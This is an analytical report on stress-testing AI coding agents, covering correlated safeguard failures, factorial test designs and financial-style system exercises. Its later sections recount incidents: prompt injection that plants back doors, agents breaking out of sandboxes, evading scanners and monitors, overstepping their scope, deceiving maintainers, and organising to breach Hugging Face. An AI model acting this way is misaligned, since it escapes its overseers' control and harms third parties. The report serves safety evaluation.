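In the first scenario, an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in a web page about a popular programming tool. An honest customer asks the agent to install the tool. The agent reads the page, follows the instructions and adds a back door to the customer's software. Engineers read only a sample of the agent's changes, and this one is not in it. The old misuse formula counts attempts by people with accounts, and it uses tests of what such people ask for to estimate the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards.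 This attacker has no account for the developer to check or close, so the attack would work even if there were no malicious users.

The second scenario involves no attacker. An agent at one firm writes a small software package with a serious fault and publishes it on a public site. Agents at a thousand other firms install it. Each firm's engineers see a routine update and assume that the package's other users have checked it. If the fault costs each firm $50,000, the total is $50 million, five times the limit in the top claim. In the old structure, a fault stayed inside one firm. A developer who raised the fault rate a thousandfold in the old risk model would get a thousand separate losses of $50,000, each far below the $10 million limit.

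### Safeguards that fail together

The thousand reviews in the second scenario all fail for the same reason, so this is a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common feature that exposes all the safeguards to the root cause. If one technician miscalibrates two pressure sensors, the miscalibration is the root cause and the technician is the coupling factor. If one jailbreak defeats both an agent and its monitor because they run on the same model, the jailbreak is the root cause and the model is the coupling factor.

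The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability q, and a fraction β of its failures has a cause that also defeats the other. Then

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)q]² + βq

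The squared term is the chance that both fail separately, and βq is the chance that they fail for a shared reason. If each fails 1% of the time and they are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the figure is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times as high.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two that each fail 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.11% |
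| Two that each fail 0.1% of the time | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Three that each fail 1% of the time | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Adding a third safeguard makes a total failure 100 times rarer if the safeguards are independent, but makes almost no difference if 10% of failures have a shared cause. In the second case, the developer would gain more by cutting that share, β, from 10% to 1%, which lowers the chance that both original safeguards fail to 0.02%.

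The usual way to do that is to make the safeguards different from each other. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which is about the Large Hadron Collider, suggests using channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources. For the coding agent, the developer could pair an AI monitor with a firewall that blocks all but a short list of sites. A persuasive argument might fool the monitor but would not affect the firewall.

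Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the checklist in IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and that critics find its scores somewhat arbitrary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out in a handbook that the model leaves out causes that defeat only some of the safeguards in a group. The commission still considers the model useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI.

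*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI auditors that share components, such as a model family or tools, with the system they check. In one calculation, β is about 46%. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would then fail together about 0.46% of the time, so the second would stop only about half of what got past the first.

### Shared errors in more capable models

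A model upgrade can make two safeguards more likely to fail together even if each one becomes more reliable. Suppose an upgrade halves each safeguard's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% but raises β, the share of those failures that have a common cause, from 10% to 40%. Both safeguards then fail together 0.003² + 0.002 of the time, or 0.20%, compared with 0.11% before. A developer who tested the safeguards separately would report that failure rates had halved and miss the increase in joint failures.

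β might rise with capability for several reasons. The developer may upgrade the agent and its monitor to the same new model. A stronger agent may also understand its safeguards well enough to find a trick that works on all of them. Even models from different companies may have the same weaknesses, because they can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods (*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, 2026).

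Most of the evidence concerns shared errors between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random guessing would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for a shared developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that harder questions explain little of it.

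Choosing a monitor from another company may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. Having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points on Helm, but by nearly 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

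The evidence makes it plausible that β rises with capability, but none of these figures is a value of β, so a developer would have to measure it for their own safeguards. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. Two monitors could also miss the same attack for different reasons. And exam questions and forecasts are very different from attacks by someone trying to get past a safeguard.

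*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) comes closer to a value, with an example of two steps in an agent's work that each fail 5% of the time. With the measured correlation, both would fail 1.67% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. That corresponds to a β of about 31% in the beta-factor model. The same correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% to 8.33%. Correlated failures therefore help when every step has to work, and are a problem only when one step is supposed to back up another.

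Safeguards can also rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes simulations in which an action goes ahead if two of three AI reviewers approve it. When all three worked from the same faulty observation, the share of unsafe tasks they approved rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. Using three different models would not help much if they all read the same misleading log. The coding agent's developer should therefore check whether the engineers and the monitor both rely on the agent's own summary of its changes.

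*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a measurement that would suit the coding agent. The measurement is a checker's miss rate on flaws made by the system it checks, divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If the monitor misses 5% of the faults that the developer's staff planted but 20% of the agent's own faults, the ratio is 4, and the monitor is much weaker than the planted-fault trial suggested. The developer would have to measure the ratio again after upgrading either the agent or the monitor. The difficulty is collecting the agent's own faults without using the monitor to find them.

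### Letting firms respond to each other

Regulators have traditionally stress-tested one financial sector at a time. In a test of banks, each bank estimates how a shock would affect it, but nobody estimates how pension funds would respond and how that would affect the banks. The Bank of England (2024) tried to fill this gap with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which it describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world.

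Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. The Bank gave them a scenario in which a geopolitical crisis shakes financial markets for ten working days and a hedge fund collapses. In the first round, which began in November 2023, the investment firms reported what they would do each day and why, and the banks reported how they would treat their clients. The Bank added up the answers and looked for cases where one firm was counting on another to do something it did not intend to do. In the second round, in 2024, the Bank made the scenario worse in the ways the first answers implied and asked the firms whether they would act differently.

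The largest mismatch concerned repo, a form of short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. The banks had the money but worried that borrowers might fail. Each bank's caution was reasonable, and so was each fund's plan, given what the fund knew. A fund manager who ran a stress test alone would have passed by assuming that the loan was available.

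The exercise also revealed a shortage of buyers for company bonds. Pension schemes, insurers and investment funds all wanted to sell at once, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion of the bonds in total. Many sellers would have found buyers only at much lower prices. In the second round, after the Bank made the scenario's market conditions worse, most banks expected to cut the amount they would hold by at least a fifth.

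The firms were stating what they would do, and the Bank concedes that their managers might be more cautious in a real crisis. The Bank also ran only two rounds, whereas firms in a real market would keep reacting to each other. Even if the amounts were wrong, the fund managers and the banks had made incompatible plans.

### An equivalent exercise for AI

Nobody appears to have run such an exercise for AI. One for the coding agent might start with the faulty package spreading between firms. The participants would be the developer, a group of customers, the site that hosts the package, and the makers of rival agents. Each would write down what it would do hour by hour and what it expected the others to do. Customers might keep their agents running because they expect the developer to shut the service down if there is any danger, while the developer might keep it running because it expects customers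 to disconnect their most important systems first. If the developer did shut it down, thousands of customers might move to a rival's agent the same afternoon and hurriedly give it broad permissions. The second round would start from the situation these decisions created.

The organiser would need several things the Bank had. Firms would have to trust it with confidential plans. It would also need to know who uses which agents, so that the participants represented a large part of the market, as the Bank's did with over 60% of trading in UK government bonds. All participants would have to start from the same date, with a record of each agent's model version, permissions and safeguards.

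Other requirements would be new. Real attackers would not take part, so a red team would have to play them. Asking agents what they would do is unreliable, so the organiser would have to run them and feed their actions into the next round. The time steps might need to be very short, because a failure as fast as Knight Capital's would end before participants could meet.

### Costs and comparisons

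System-level scenarios take much more effort to test than parameter-level shocks. The Bank's exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. STPA can take much less effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects that had led to at least four major incidents. An earlier analysis would probably have caught those defects. However, the pilot was about keeping services running rather than preventing severe harm, and one of the two people who reported it co-wrote the STPA handbook.

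System-level scenarios are also hard to repeat. Two teams could draw different control structures for the same product and find different scenarios. The Bank's results depended on the date it chose, 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the repo market for UK government bonds than they borrowed, but within a year they had become large net borrowers. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could then cause up to £5 billion of extra government bond sales, more than doubling the sales in the exercise. Agents and their permissions may change faster than the hedge funds' positions did.

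These problems make it hard to tell whether one release is safer than another. The developer can test every release against the same set of structural scenarios, adding new ones as they come up. The developer can also add a scenario to the risk model as a new term with a wide range of values, then test it as a parameter-level shock. The scenario is then part of the same calculation as the other risks, but the range will often rest on little more than expert judgement.

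The Bank of England has found the approach useful enough to continue with a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, which its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) covers. Mylius argues that qualitative analysis may be the best available method when data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Qualitative analysis can also lead to a decision without any estimate of probability. For example, if the coding agent doesn't need to publish packages, the developer can block it from doing so.

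## Running AI systems under changed conditions

The coding agent's developer can work out by reasoning alone that internet access threatens the Isolation and Conduct claims. But they have to run the successor with that access to measure how often it would overstep its instructions. Some of the most informative runs use configurations the developer doesn't plan to release, such as the successor without internet access.

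### Factorial experiments

In a factorial experiment, researchers choose two or more conditions, set levels for each, and test every combination. The smallest useful version for the coding agent has two models (current and successor) and two levels of internet access (none and unrestricted), which makes four configurations. It is tempting to test only the product on sale and the product planned. Suppose the developer does so and finds that the share of tasks in which the agent oversteps its instructions rises from 1% to 12%. At least three explanations fit those two numbers:

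| Explanation | Current, offline | Successor, offline | Current, online | Successor, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model matters | 1% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| Only internet access matters | 1% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| The combination matters | 1% | 2% | 3% | 12% |

Keeping the successor offline would solve the problem if only internet access matters, but wouldn't help if only the model matters. If the combination matters, each change does little damage alone, and the interaction is 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8 percentage points. Comparing only the old product with the new one doesn't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't help the developer choose a remedy or predict what the next model will do.

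A factorial experiment also uses its runs efficiently. With 100 runs in each of the four configurations, the developer can use all 400 to estimate the average effect of the model, since half used each model, and the same 400 to estimate the effect of internet access. Estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs if results vary about equally in every configuration. The average effect of the model is the mean of two differences between the models (offline and online), while the interaction is one difference minus the other, so its standard error is twice as large.

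When a developer compares a successor with the current model, everything else has to stay the same, including how long the agent may work. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes a model's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A developer who gave the successor a larger computing budget would be measuring the combined effect of the new model and the extra computing power.

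### Six models and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied this design to the February 2026 versions of six leading models. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model reasons step by step and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) comments on the answer, and the model may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

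The four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 scored evaluations. He discarded all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy answers because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Developers could also test the wrong version by mistake, so they should check which model produced the answers.

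Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The effects of ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible.

The results for individual models differed much more:

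| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
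| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Suppose a developer uses GPT-5.2 directly and plans to switch to Opus 4.6 and add a map-reduce scaffold at the same time. Tested separately, the new model raises the rate of safe answers by 11.8 points and the scaffold lowers it by 6.9, so adding the two effects predicts an increase from 73.4% to 78.3%. The actual rate for Opus 4.6 with map-reduce is 69.7%, which is below the starting rate and, because of an interaction between the two changes, 8.6 points below the prediction. The interaction is also present on the odds scale, where map-reduce cut the odds of a safe answer by 60% for Opus 4.6 and by only 28% for GPT-5.2.

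The average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy hid large differences between models. Overall, the scaffold raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But on the same questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Testing the scaffold with only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

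The critic's small average effect also hides a large drop in accuracy on one type of question. The bias benchmark contains some questions that can be answered from the accompanying passage and others that can't, for which the correct response is that the answer is unknown. With the critic, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the others rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. Improvements in truthfulness and sycophancy offset most of the loss in the pooled score.

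Gringras investigated this kind of error by changing how insistently the scaffold told the model to check for bias. The most aggressive instructions lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). Models became more likely to say that the answer couldn't be determined even when the passage contained it. Rewording an AI reviewer's instructions could therefore change the result for the coding agent too, so "has an AI reviewer" is too vague a description of a safeguard.

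### Separating the scaffold from the measurement

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the scaffold changing the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the model mostly dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras recorded 150 of these splits. In 75 of them, the original question contained markers for answer options, but at any one later position, at most five of the inputs still contained them. The model answered the parts as open questions, then had to convert its answers back into a choice.

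In a separate experiment with five models, he asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 4.8 higher on bias, but 9.2 lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while an AI judge marked the open-ended ones. The model that looked safest on sycophancy also changed with the format, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in open-ended answers.

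Gringras then tested 200 questions about bias and truthfulness with the answer options restored to every part of each split question. This small repair to the scaffold helped some models much more than others. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16 points without the options and 1.5 points with them. For GPT-5.2, the loss fell from 15 points to 9. Restoring the options made no difference for Llama 4. The repair also changed the instructions in the prompts, so he can't say exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options.

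The original drop still matters. Gringras calls it "operationally real", because anyone who put these models in this scaffold would get the worse scores. It is less clear what the drop shows about the model. If the coding agent's successor did badly in a new scaffold, the developer would have to check whether it had behaved worse or whether the scaffold had garbled the task, since the remedies differ.

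The scoring method can matter as much as the scaffold. If Gringras had used a keyword search for refusals instead of an AI judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. Keyword searches easily misclassify an agent's long answers.

Across all the results, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. A scaffold can still matter for a particular model. Two of the three scaffolds had little average effect, but opposite effects on different models cancel out in an average. A developer deploys one model in one scaffold, so they need the figure for that pair.

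Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That range runs from useless to very good, so he argues against basing release decisions on such a score. An interval this wide is unsurprising with only six models and four benchmarks, and the study doesn't show that combined scores are worthless.

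The study also tested stand-ins for safety (bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals), and Gringras leaves open whether tests of catastrophic risks are equally sensitive to format and scaffold. The scaffolds were simple and had no access to outside systems. Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the main tool for building the test software, so he calls for an independent replication. Leaving Opus 4.6 out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. The six models come from six companies, so comparing them gives little evidence about what happens when one company upgrades its own model.

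Other studies differ on how much scaffolds matter. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the underlying model did. He also cites Rosser and Foerster, who improved safety by 79.4% by automatically searching for safer arrangements of several agents. A new scaffold can therefore improve safety as well as reduce it.

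### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI's cybersecurity tests are much closer to the coding agent's situation, because the agents work for hours and have real tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people in the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

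Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. This large difference is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs had been independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single unusual run could have led to several others. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Some agents overstepped even with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration can't be the full explanation.

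The effect of internet access is harder to judge. All the runs described in the incident report had internet access on and classifiers off, so they don't show what changing either condition would do. The agents could not have reached anyone outside without a connection, but most runs stayed within bounds despite having one, so access alone was not enough to cause a violation. Testing whether classifiers would have prevented the violations would require runs with them switched on.

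The instructions may have contributed too. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not tell them how they could use the internet. AISI had thought models with alignment training did not need such instructions.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. That judgement no longer held for more capable models in the same setup, and AISI admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough.

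### The September simulation

AISI's September test compared models entirely in simulation, with the classifiers off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the agents had no real internet access and that Astra had received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

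Because the agents could not affect each other through the live internet, the gap between Astra and Sol is better evidence of a difference between models than the July figures are. But a model that tries to attack and fails counts the same as one that never tries, so Sol's lower rate could reflect less skill or more restraint. In a safety case, less skill would support an inability argument, which the next upgrade might invalidate, while more restraint would support a trustworthiness argument. Counting attempts and completed attacks separately would help to distinguish the two.

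The test also differed slightly between models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Repeating the test with an automated "no" would show how much of Astra's rate depends on the original reply.

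AISI also tested Astra with stricter instructions, which said that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so stricter wording is not a sufficient safeguard for this model. Comparing the effect of the wording on Astra and Sol would require the rates of these attacks for both models under both sets of instructions.

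Help Net Security gives only the percentages, not the number of runs, so it is hard to tell whether chance could explain the gap between Astra and Sol. The percentages would fit 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, a difference that chance would rarely produce. They would also fit 7 in 24 and 1 in 16, in which case chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation.

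In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

Both results could be right. Astra might behave better than Sol in everyday work but worse in a difficult hacking task with its classifiers off, which would be an interaction between model and setting. But OpenAI and AISI used different tasks and counted different things, so their results can't establish this interaction. A factorial experiment that ran both models on both kinds of task with the same scoring could. OpenAI cautions in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

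### Later tests and other environments

Results can also be too clear-cut to reveal an interaction. In December 2026, AISI published results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, without internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With one model at zero and two at 100%, making the task slightly easier or harder might not change these results, even if the models differ in how sensitive they are to its difficulty.

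A configuration error had also given the agents more initial access to the network than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show how they would perform starting from outside it. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network. If it runs several models from both positions, it will have a factorial experiment in capability and access.

AISI varied conditions more widely in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a study of why models act against their users' intentions. The paper reports that critics objected to earlier work because researchers had gone looking for bad behaviour, which makes it hard to know how common such behaviour is. The study instead varied 12 factors systematically across 11 environments, with five or six models in each of four capability groups. On average, the largest effects came from instructions about the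 goal, conflicts between goals, explicit warnings against actions that people would disapprove of, and instructions about whether to act independently. Grouping the models by capability let the researchers examine whether stronger models respond to different factors, the question a developer faces before an upgrade.

These four factors are easy to change in a test. The coding agent's developer should therefore treat the wording of the task as a separate condition, especially since open sign-up will bring customers who write vaguer instructions than the 50 firms do.

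### What the coding agent's developer could afford

Testing every combination of the four planned changes, at two levels each, would take 16 configurations. The developer can avoid most of them by running a small experiment for each claim and varying only the conditions likely to affect that claim.

| Claim | Conditions to vary | Configurations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model, scaffold | 4 | Computing |
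| Isolation | Model, internet access | 4 | Computing |
| Conduct | Model, internet access, clear or vague instructions | 8 | Computing |
| Review | Model, share of changes reviewed | 4 | Engineers' time |

The Users claim is missing because running the agent says nothing about who will sign up.

In AISI's December test, the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Most coding tasks are probably shorter than an attack on a whole network, so $168 is a cautious assumption for the computing cost per run.

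At 300 attempts per configuration, the Isolation experiment would take 1,200 attempts and cost about $200,000, compared with about $655,000 for testing all 13 scenarios from the earlier list. This saving depends on the assumption that open sign-up and sampled review don't affect whether the agent can escape, so the developer should spend some of the money saved on attempts with the whole planned release.

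Testing conduct could cost less if overstepping is as common as it was in AISI's simulation. Suppose the developer changes only the model and internet access, and the agent oversteps in 6% of runs in three configurations and 29% in the fourth. The developer would need about 56 runs per configuration, or 224 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction between the two changes at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs would cost about $38,000. If the fourth rate were 18%, the interaction would be about half as large, and the developer would need around 173 runs per configuration, costing $116,000 in total. Adding vague instructions as a third condition would double the number of configurations from four to eight.

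These sums are modest for a product whose safety case concerns losses above $10 million. Some precautions add little to the cost. The developer can give every configuration the same tasks, as Gringras did, so that none scores better just because its tasks were easier. They should reset the environment after each run so that later agents can't find what earlier ones left behind. They should also use simulated websites, because an agent that oversteps on the live internet may harm someone. AISI's free tool optstop can stop running a configuration once its estimate is precise enough and continue with those whose estimates are less certain.

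Trials of review are harder to fund because they take engineers away from their work. The same engineers can review under every configuration, so that differences in how careful they are don't skew the comparison. Different engineers should take the configurations in different orders, since they may get better at spotting planted faults or grow tired of looking as the trial goes on.

If the budget covers tests of only three of the four combinations of model and internet access, the developer should skip the current model with internet access. They could then no longer calculate the interaction between the two changes, but they could still compare the successor offline and online and decide whether to launch it without a connection.

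## What stress tests reveal and what they miss

The coding agent's developer could run every experiment in that budget and still be wrong about a condition they never thought to vary. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three failures of this kind, all in models they were testing or using internally. The failures are good evidence about which assumptions break, but hindsight can make them look easier to foresee than they were. A fairer test is to pick a date before each incident and ask what someone writing scenarios on that date could have known. A scenario as general as "the sandbox fails" would have been enough, even if the writer couldn't predict what the model would do next.

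### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work alone for very long periods and released to a limited group of its staff. OpenAI had relied on tests and safeguards that suited earlier models. The tests covered shorter tasks, and many of the safeguards judged one action at a time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them.

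The new model often kept going when it was blocked. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, while the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got around a scanner that had blocked the attempt. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access.

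A scenario writer could reasonably have included this failure. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, so it followed that the model wouldn't stop when the sandbox blocked it. The clash between the two sets of instructions was much harder to foresee, but the scenario didn't need it. The writer had to notice that the older models' good record had two possible explanations. Either the sandbox was strong or the models gave up early, and only a strong sandbox would still protect OpenAI after the upgrade.

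The one-hour duration also matters, because the sandbox would have passed a test that stopped after 30 minutes. The coding agent's developer should therefore let each of the 300 Isolation attempts run for as long as a customer could leave the agent working.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before it published that account on 20 July. So it already knew that a persistent model could escape a sandbox when its agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

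OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that protect its products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* adds that OpenAI assumed the models would stay inside their sandbox. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other. But they could all reach one internal service that supplied their software packages and had its own internet connection, so their isolation from the internet and from each other depended on that service.

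Several conditions had changed together. The main model was new and very persistent, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets, and many ran in parallel. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days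 after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The investigators give approximate figures. They spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. The evidence about what staff knew beforehand comes mostly from OpenAI.

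In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. These conditions were not independent, so they were more likely to occur together than three unrelated rare events would be. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to look for a way out and find the other agents. Giving persistent agents impossible tasks and a large budget therefore made all three conditions likely.

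Here is what OpenAI's staff had seen by three earlier dates:

| Date | What staff had seen | Scenario it would have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents that should be separate share what they learn |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents misusing the package service | The package service is not a barrier |
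| 5 July | Evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service | Agents defeat the service again after its repair |

After the June alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

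By 7 July, writing a scenario in which the package service failed took no foresight. In April it would have taken some, although what happens if a shared service fails is a routine question about common-cause failures. But hardly anyone would have written a scenario for the attack itself, in which hundreds of agents organised themselves and broke into another company. One of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident".

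Judgements of OpenAI's staff need the same care. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the models probed their surroundings and communicated more and more during training, and that this "was not that hidden". But OpenAI measured those trends after the attack, using monitors it had improved to detect these behaviours, so the measurements don't show what anyone could see in June. The 27 June alert is much stronger evidence, because responders made the connection at the time. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

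### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The test environment did not match its description, as had been assumed. Such a configuration error may do no harm for years if the models under test are too weak to exploit it. It becomes dangerous when a stronger model runs in the same environment, so the error and the upgrade together form a joint shift.

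Developers can plan for an environment that differs from its description without forecasting anything about AI, because people misconfigure computers all the time. AISI made such errors in two of its own tests in 2026, once in the agents' instructions and once in their starting access. Nobody could have been expected to predict those particular mistakes, but the coding agent's developer should assume that "no internet access" is sometimes false and ask what the successor would do when it is.

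### Which failures a test tends to find

The incidents, together with the earlier calculations, suggest a rough division:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does a stress test tend to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A number exceeds its limit | Three moderate increases multiply the risk of misuse by 60 | Yes, if the formula is right |
| A margin disappears | A sandbox that held for earlier models gives way after an hour | Yes, if the test goes far enough |
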